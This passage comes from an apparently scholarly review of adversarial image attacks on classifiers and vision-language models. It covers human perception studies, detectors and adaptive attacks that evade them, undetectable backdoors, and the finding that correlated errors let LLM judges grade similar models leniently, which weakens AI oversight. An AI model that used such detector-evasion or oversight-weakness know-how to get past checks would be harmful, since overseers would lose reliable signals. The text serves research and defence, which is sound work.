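At 16/255, the extra text also clearly helped FARE-LLaVA, raising the number of steps an attack needed from 18.8 to 27.2, and no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded within 100 steps. So the extra text helped when the attack was not much stronger than those used in training.

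The number of attack steps is a weak measure of safety because an attacker can run more of them. Repeating a sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning, and it requires a defender who already knows the right answer. A perturbation budget of 64/255 is also large enough to change what the picture shows. For example, the football that Delta2-LLaVA called a cube after the attack had started to look like a cube.

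More reasoning did not reliably protect newer commercial models either in tests by Nie and colleagues. For reasoning to protect a model against altered images, a developer would first have to make the encoder robust, which would take more training and probably reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

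## Images that mislead people as well as models

An attack on an ordinary network usually looks like noise when amplified, because it changes patterns too faint for people to see. An adversarially trained network is insensitive to many of those patterns, so an attacker has to change features that both the network and people use, such as edges, textures or colours. These changes may hide the real object or add parts of another one.

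Bartoldson and colleagues saw both effects when they attacked their best CIFAR-10 network. Some of the altered pictures had features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network changed recognisable content, but they allowed much larger changes to the images.

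In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed more than 80% of the time that someone had altered an image at a perturbation budget of 8/255. This does not mean the changes misled them, since a person can see that something is wrong with a picture of a horse and still recognise the horse.

### The human test on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

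The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, which the team calls deceptive, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object of the right class.

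The participants labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly on average, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The team estimated human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.46% by assuming that people would label all the other 7,371 images correctly.

This is weak evidence about how robust people are. Only three people judged the images, all of them from the team, and nobody checked the 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network rather than the judges. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure does not show how people would do against images designed to fool them.

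Some of the errors had nothing to do with the attack. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which implies that people also misread more than a tenth of the clean ones, since images of 32 by 32 pixels are often hard to read. Such errors would account for 3 or 4 points of the 9.5-point shortfall, so the close match with the scaling law's 90% ceiling may be partly luck.

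Invalid images can also appear during training. In one example, the ten-step attack used for adversarial training made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse". A network trained on many such images would learn to ignore real evidence.

### Brief glimpses and small biases

Images made to fool ordinary networks can also mislead people, but only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave ten ImageNet networks an added layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then made images that fooled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough to notice. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and chose between two classes, such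 as cat and dog.

To test whether people made extra errors only because the changes had spoiled the picture, the team also tried turning each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the class the picture had been altered towards more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

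Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what seem to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and say that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. A separate group with unlimited time confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time with the attacked images and 8.9% with the control images.

Their new experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, each altered towards a different wrong class, and chose the copy that looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might be asked which of two copies of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the copy altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the team had not used to make the images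 chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

The bias appeared in several experiments with nearly 400 people each, so it is real, but it is tiny. Participants made few errors when asked to name the object in a single attacked picture, even at a perturbation of 16/255. The images are therefore valid adversarial examples, although they influence people slightly.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out which label a machine had given to a strange or altered picture, and found some agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people were partly making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice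 of images and answers.

### Attacks made on robust networks

The effect is far larger when the attacker uses an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. They showed the altered images for 200 milliseconds each to 119 online participants, who chose from nine kinds of animal.

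At an L2 budget of 30, images made with one of the robust networks led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Images made with the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same budget. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the result.

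A budget of 30 is ten times the budget used to train that network, and about five times the largest L2 change that the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. But it is well below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and people can still recognise the object when random noise of this size is added. The participants had no "cannot tell" option, so some of the 90% were probably guesses about unclear pictures, but guessing cannot explain why 60% chose the intended class.

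People also remained harder to fool than the robust network. Changes to the images had to be about twice as large to cause the same share of errors in people, even though the comparison used a separately trained copy of the network, so the attacker had no direct access to either people or the network.

Images made with the network trained at a perturbation budget of 3 changed people's answers more efficiently than images made with the networks trained at 1 or 10. Training against larger perturbations therefore did not steadily bring networks closer to human perception.

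The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether it misleads people. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to classify photographs covered with one of their most effective geometric patterns. The pattern was obvious, but people still chose the correct class out of ten more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level.

### A November 2026 test of shared categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks divide pictures into classes as people do, which one might conclude if attacks on these networks change what people see. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example when one labelled a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten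 people judging each picture.

The classifiers' answers matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choice no more often than chance.

The experiment's design explains part of this result. Whichever answer a person picks, one of the two classifiers agrees and the other does not, so the average score over the four classifiers had to be 50%. Individual classifiers could still have scored higher or lower. In a simulation where people judged as one of the classifiers did, that classifier scored about 86%. No classifier stood out in this way with real participants.

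A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Neither larger classifiers nor more robust ones agreed with people significantly more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest trend.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near real photographs, and the generated pictures lie further away. A robust network can share enough visual features with people that attacks generated with it mislead them, even if its boundaries between classes differ from theirs.

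### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when an image has been altered to show something else. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits automatically by moving each one towards the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They also altered digits by hand. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an L-infinity budget of 0.4), people gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

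One certified defence had a robust accuracy of 87% at that budget, measured against the original labels. On the altered digits, the network's labels matched people's only 60% of the time for the automatic attack and 12% for the handmade one. More robust networks generally did worse on this test because they had learned to ignore changes that mattered.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied a more extreme version in July 2026. The attack searches for an image x′ that satisfies

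f(x′) = y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε,

so ε is now the smallest change allowed. Each step lowers the loss for the original label, and a projection pushes the image back out if it comes too close to the original. Five people labelled the resulting CIFAR-10 images, with "cannot tell" as an option. They also labelled images with random noise of the same L2 size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| L2 distance | People, attacked images | People, random noise | Network, attacked images |
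|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 81 | 100 |
| 5 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 37 | 44 | 100 |
| 12 | 9 | 8 | 100 |
| 16 | 8 | 5 | 100 |

At a distance of 16, people chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the attacked images, while the network remained almost completely confident. Only five people took part, and each figure for the attacked images rests on 12 to 40 judgements, so the differences between the two columns for people mean little. Any change this large makes a small picture hard to recognise, but it is striking that the attacker can make one while keeping the network confident.

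Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy still kept its original answer on every image at the largest distance. Detectors based on low confidence flagged none of the images. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, but that detector flagged none when the attack also targeted it, and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded.

Borji's images resemble fooling images, since most of them no longer show anything recognizable. Tramèr and colleagues' digits are a clearer failure because people can see a different correct answer. Both kinds are possible because networks assign far too wide a range of images to each class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in orders of magnitude more independent ways than the natural images people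 assign to it.

### Whether a shared mistake counts

Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a horse so that nearly everyone calls it a dog, and the network does too. One view is that the network is wrong, because the photograph was of a horse. Elsayed and colleagues define a mistake as any answer that differs from the label people gave the clean image. They point out that if a mistake meant disagreeing with people, adversarial examples for people would be impossible. This view also suits a security team whose system has to record which animal was in front of the camera, because "dog" is a false record even if a guard would have written the same.

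But Elsayed and colleagues also assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class, and that assumption fails here. Fort, like Bartoldson and colleagues, takes the opposing view that the picture now shows a dog. A network that still labeled it a horse would make the same error as the certified digit classifier.

For deceptive images, the second view fits the definition of an adversarial example better, since the original label has to remain correct. But a brief misreading does not by itself make an image invalid. Many of Elsayed and colleagues' participants mistook an altered spider for a snake at a glance, but people with more time usually saw a spider, so both the network and the hurried person were wrong. For ambiguous images, where no label is clearly right, the best response may be to reject the image, which ordinary benchmarks do not allow.

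Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing 727 invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and their estimate of human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain much of the apparent limit on human accuracy, but they don't explain the gap between the network and people, which stays at about 17 points.

Removing the invalid images could also overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack looks for any image that produces a wrong answer, whether or not the original object is still visible, so a different change within the same perturbation budget might have fooled the network and left the object recognisable. The list of invalid images also comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on another would produce different images, which people would have to judge.

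Requiring the attacker to find a valid image would be better, as Bartoldson and colleagues also suggest, but a program that could check validity reliably would have to recognise objects about as well as people do. Until such a program exists, testers could publish the usual score together with the share of failures that people judged invalid, which was 28% for this network.

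## Whether failures become harder to spot as models grow

The argument that failures get harder to spot as models grow combines several claims. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so a tester needs more trials to see one. The mistakes that remain look natural, so people overlook them. The signs that detectors rely on disappear. Fluent answers make it hard for users to notice when a model has misread an image. Strong attacks on large models take so much computation that testers use weak ones and overestimate robustness. These claims concern different observers, so some can be true while others are false, and several depend on something other than model size.

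### Rare failures and random testing

Suppose a model fails on a share r of the images it meets, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

A tester who wants a good chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3,000 images if the model fails once in 1,000, and about 3 million if it fails once in a million. Labelling 3 million images at ten seconds each takes about four years of full-time work. If the labellers make one mistake in 1,000, the tester will have to find about three real failures among about 3,000 wrong labels. A service that handles 10 million images a day would still fail about ten times a day at the one-in-a-million rate.

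Accidental failures, then, do become harder to spot as models grow. But attackers, and testers who use attacks, search for failures deliberately. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, attacked 283 ImageNet models on 1,000 photographs each and succeeded on every photograph with every model. Even the record-holding CIFAR-10 model from Bartoldson and colleagues fails on 26% of images under AutoAttack, so testing ten images gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Failures will become hard to find this way only when robust accuracy gets close to 100%.

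The reply has limits. An attack searches only the changes its designer allows, so a search for faint perturbations would miss the striped fence that confuses a stereo camera. A successful attack also shows only that a failure exists, not how often ordinary users encounter it. Finally, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant a flaw that no efficient test will find.

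Testers can't save much work by reusing the failures of an earlier, smaller model. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) takes the images that at least one of two small image classifiers gets wrong and measures the share that both get wrong. That share was about 70% for two copies of the same network with different random starting weights, but 35% for a network with 22,000 parameters and a version with 4.7 million. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the larger network makes fewer mistakes, but the paper reports more change than the difference in accuracy would explain. It is unknown whether the same holds for models with billions of parameters.

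### Whether the remaining failures look more natural

Linsley and colleagues also measured where successful attacks change an image. For each photograph, they ran three steps of PGD at different L2 budgets to find the smallest change that altered the model's answer. They then correlated that change with a map of the parts of the object that people find useful for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attack changes those parts most, and a negative correlation means that it concentrates elsewhere.

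It took larger changes to fool more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the change. But the changes moved away from the parts of the image people use. For MixNet-L, which is 79% accurate on ImageNet, the changes had an average correlation of 0.38 with the human maps. For the most accurate model, a giant vision transformer with 90% accuracy, the correlation was −0.15. Attacks on more accurate ordinary models are therefore easier to see and look less like a real change to the object, which is close to the opposite of the claim that failures become harder to spot. Linsley and colleagues add that people may still dismiss such noise as harmless distortion.

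The result for the size of the change is less certain. A three-step attack can easily miss a smaller change that would have worked, and it may miss more of them on some models than on others. The L2 norm also grows with resolution. The giant transformer takes images 336 pixels across, so the same average change to each value gives an L2 norm 1.5 times as large as it would at 224 pixels. Resolution can't fully explain the trend, because it was just as strong with the L-infinity norm. The study also ranks models by accuracy, which depends on training data and design as well as size.

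Training has a clearer effect. The study included four adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, which took large changes to fool and were moderately aligned with the human maps, but were much less accurate than the best models. It also included models trained with a "neural harmonizer", which penalises a network when its gradients emphasise different parts of an object from those people rely on. Attacks on harmonised models distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture alone. A harmonised ResNet-50 failed after an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate.

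Networks of the same design and size can fail in ways that look quite different, depending on their training. Human tests by Gaziv and colleagues, which compared robust and ordinary versions of ResNet50, support this. Size matters indirectly, because the best results from adversarial training need large networks. Models' failures will probably look more natural if developers use the extra capacity for adversarial training, but there is no good reason to expect this if they only make ordinary models bigger.

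### Whether detectors lose their signal

An ideal study would compare small and large models from one family while holding the detector's false-alarm rate fixed, but none appears to have been published. A few papers on detectors report results for more than one model, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives average AUC in per cent against fixed attacks. DeiT-Tiny has about 6 million parameters. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 both have nearly 90 million, and the number at the end of each name is the width in pixels of the patches into which the model divides an image.

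| Detector | Dataset | DeiT-Tiny | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.0 | 99.2 | 95.9 |
| Local dimensionality, tested by Wu and colleagues | ImageNet | 77.9 | 77.5 | 70.7 |
| Text prompts, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Tiny-ImageNet | not tested | 99.4 | 94.2 |

A fifteenfold difference in model size changed the AUC by less than half a point, whereas a change in patch width at almost the same model size changed it by 3 to 7 points. The size comparison is confounded, because DeiT-Tiny was also trained differently and took smaller images as input. Still, the results show how easily the effect of another design choice could be mistaken for an effect of size.

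*ViTGuard* (2024) provides more evidence on patch width, testing several detectors on two base-size transformers with nine attacks on each of three datasets. The local dimensionality detector had a lower AUC with the wider patches in 26 of the 27 comparisons, while feature squeezing had a higher AUC with them in seven of the nine comparisons on CIFAR-10. The direction of the effect depends on the detector, and the same may well be true of the effect of model size.

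A small drop in AUC can also hide a much larger drop in detection rate. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed all but the simplest features from their prompt-based detector, its AUC against PGD fell from 98.7% to 94.7%, but its detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 93% to 74%. A detector could therefore become much less useful on larger models while its AUC fell by only a few points.

Whether an attacker knows about the detector affects detection far more than any difference between models found so far. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of clean images in four vision-language models. The embeddings of clean images mostly vary along a few directions, and an attack tends to push an image's embedding off them. On a set of captioned photographs, the paper's nearest-neighbour detector had an AUC of 100% for a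 CLIP transformer and 99.8% for ALBEF. When the attack also targeted the detector, these fell to 61.2% and 51.4%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUC of 61.2% means catching about 11% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, although the paper describes the method as robust. The team tested only one size of each model.

*ViTGuard* reports an adaptive attack at fixed false-alarm rates. Its detector hides part of the image, has a second network fill in the gaps, and checks whether the classifier's internal activity changes. With false alarms at 1%, the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 24.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.6% of Tiny-ImageNet images. But even with no detector, it fooled the classifier on only 55.8% and 42.4% of images, respectively, while an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on almost every image. The adaptive attack was therefore weak,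 and a stronger one would probably evade the detector more often.

Two studies vary model size within one family, DINOv2, a set of general-purpose vision models trained without labels, but neither is about detecting attacks. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared versions with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters on finding unusual items after seeing four normal examples. The smallest worked best, and its lead grew when an attacker altered the test images by up to 8/255. The researchers suggest that a small change in the image shifts the features more in larger networks.

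If that is right, it makes larger models easier to attack, but it should also help a detector that measures distance from clean images, at least when the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who also targets the detector could use the same sensitivity to move an image's features back among those of clean images. The study tested neither possibility.

The other study, *Beyond Classification* (2025), cleaned images with a diffusion model before passing them to DINOv2. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on unattacked images, but heavy cleaning reduced performance by about the same proportion at every size. A detector that compares a model's output before and after cleaning raises a false alarm when the output for an unattacked image changes too much, so this weakly suggests that its false-alarm rate would not depend much on model size.

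None of this evidence shows that detectors lose their signal as models grow. Li and colleagues even found that their detector worked better with more accurate classifiers, though the networks were small. But the evidence is too indirect to rule the claim out.

### An experiment that would settle the detector question

A proper test needs models that differ only in size. A team could run it as follows:

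1. Train five vision transformers, with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, on the same images at the same resolution and patch width. Train each one several times from different random weights.
2. Fit the same kinds of detector to every model, choosing layers and settings by the same procedure. Set each threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of clean images.
3. Design attacks on each classifier and detector together, and keep adding steps and restarts until they stop helping.
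4. For each image, find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the smallest that produces a wrong label without an alarm.

The ratio of the second change to the first measures how much harder the detector makes the attacker's job. If the ratio fell steadily as models grew, adversarial examples would be getting harder to detect. A ratio is needed because a larger classifier may be harder to fool even without a detector, which would make its detector look better than it is. Detection rates at a fixed budget are worth publishing too, but a strong adaptive attack might push them close to zero at every model size, which would hide any trend.

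Testing 10,000 clean images would give the team the false-alarm rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and testing 1,000 attacked images per model would give the detection rate to within about 3 points. Repeating the tests with adversarially trained models would separate the effect of model size from that of training.

Using DINOv2 would avoid the need for training, but its developers trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest, so the versions may have unusually similar weaknesses. The attacks should take a manageable amount of computing time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's main experiments, which covered 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, took about 70 hours on a few graphics processors. Thorough adaptive attacks would take longer.

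### Fluent answers and hidden misreadings

If a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon", anyone who looks at it can see the mistake. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* contrasts such labels with the judgments that vision-language models write for users, which give no sign that the model responded as if it had seen a different image. When a model answers that the acne drug in an altered image is safe during pregnancy, it doesn't mention which medicine it identified, so the user has nothing to compare with the picture.

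The paper distinguishes two kinds of trust that an attacker can exploit. People may believe a model's answers, and a platform may assume a picture is acceptable because a model processed it without refusing. In the second case, there may be no written answer to check.

Errors can become harder to spot when a model answers with a confident paragraph instead of a label. This comes from the form of the answer rather than directly from the model's size, since even a small vision-language model can write such a paragraph, while a classifier with a billion parameters still returns a label. Size probably contributes by making models useful enough that people ask them for conclusions and stop checking.

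A fluent description can also expose a misreading. If the model had to begin with "this is a prenatal supplement", a user who could read the packet would know that something was wrong. Similarly, LLaVA's description of a water bird as a person swimming is a more obvious mistake than a wrong bird name would be. Asking the model to describe the picture first takes little effort, but it helps only if the user looks at the picture and knows enough to judge the description. It would not help much when the model misidentifies a person the user doesn't recognize.

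The published success rates are based on the models' answers and do not measure how many users would believe those answers. A study could test this by showing people the same misreadings as labels, as conclusions alone, and as conclusions with a description, then counting how many they catch in each form.

### The cost of strong attacks

Linsley and colleagues give one of the few published figures for how much computing time an attack on many models takes. Their three-step search took 30 minutes to four hours per model for 1,000 images, using eight graphics processors. At that rate, attacking all 283 models would take 6 to 47 days. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, a 100-step version would take 17 hours to nearly six days per model. They chose their attack partly because it could cover so many models in a reasonable time.

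A more robust model also takes more computation to test than a fragile one of the same size. AutoAttack can stop testing an image once an attack succeeds, but if the attacks keep failing, it has to run all four, including the Square Attack, which can use up to 5,000 queries.

These attacks take little compute compared with adversarial training, so a developer who can train a robust model can also attack it properly. The record CIFAR-10 network trained on 500 million images, at about 27 runs of the network per image, or 13.5 billion runs. Even if each of the 10,000 test images needed 5,000 queries, testing would take 50 million runs, or 0.4% of the training. A larger network needs more compute per run in both training and testing, so testing does not become a larger share of the total.

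Outsiders without the weights can test a commercial model by querying it, but 5,000 queries on each of 1,000 images adds up to 5 million requests. At an assumed price of one cent per request, one test of one model costs $50,000, and the company may replace the model a few months later. Transfer attacks are much cheaper, but they miss failures that an attacker with the weights would find, so public estimates of closed models' robustness are likely to be too high.

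However, attacks that use little computing power do not always give misleading results. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD alone came within a percentage point of the full AutoAttack result. The largest errors in earlier sections came from attacks poorly suited to the defence, which more computing power would not have fixed. Computing power is a serious obstacle mainly for testing defences that are slow to run, such as diffusion purifiers.

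### Larger models as checkers

Size can also help the defender, because a large general-purpose model has learned many features that a detector can use. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) describes a tool that finds edited regions in pictures by feeding DINOv3's features to a small network, which marks each pixel as original or altered. The designers kept this network simple so that any difference in results would come from DINOv3's features. But people who edit pictures aren't usually optimising against the detector, so success at this task doesn't show that the same features would withstand an adaptive attack.

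Comparing the outputs of two models can also help reveal an attack. Chen and colleagues' driving system scores how consistent the objects detected by two models are. For one pair of models, the score averaged 0.91 on clean images. An attack on the object detector alone reduced it to 0.10. An attack on both models at once gave 0.34, because the models detected different false objects. When the attacker also tried to make the two outputs match, the score rose to 0.52, still well below the average for clean images.

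This works because two lists of objects can disagree in many more ways than two single labels can. An attacker who chooses the wrong label in advance can make separate models agree on it. Assistants from three companies described the same altered panda as a dog, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the attack.

Even without an attacker, a second model is a good check only if it makes different mistakes. Take two models that are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of images, and the second would miss 10% of the first one's errors. Counting the cases where both are right or both are wrong, they would match on 82% of images by chance alone. A common measure of shared errors corrects for this:

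k = (observed match − match by chance) / (1 − match by chance).

If the two models matched on 91% of images, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Both would be wrong on 5.5% of images, so the second model would miss 55% of the first one's errors. It would be a much worse checker than before, even though its accuracy would be the same.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, since a checker would notice the difference, and also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more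 similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

They also found that models acting as judges were lenient towards models that make similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The leniency was weaker but still present after the team adjusted for differences in accuracy.

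A second study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer, using data on up to 349 models. Models from the same company or with the same basic design were also more likely to do so. In an extreme case, a 90-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model and a related 70-billion-parameter language model gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

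All of this evidence comes from unaltered text questions. The evidence from images is more limited. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six examples in which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer and largely ignored the relevant part of the image. The researchers picked these examples because all three models failed on them, so the examples show that shared errors happen but not how often. The success of transfer attacks is stronger evidence that vision models share weaknesses.

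A smaller checker might make errors that are more independent of the large model's. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, the mistakes of two models with different designs but similar sizes were more alike than those of two models with the same design but different sizes. But a small model is less accurate, so it would disagree with the large one on many clean images and raise false alarms. By contrast, Chen and colleagues got their best results from pairs with similar designs. It is an open question which kind of pair works better for a large vision-language model, and testing this would require attacks aimed at both models at once.
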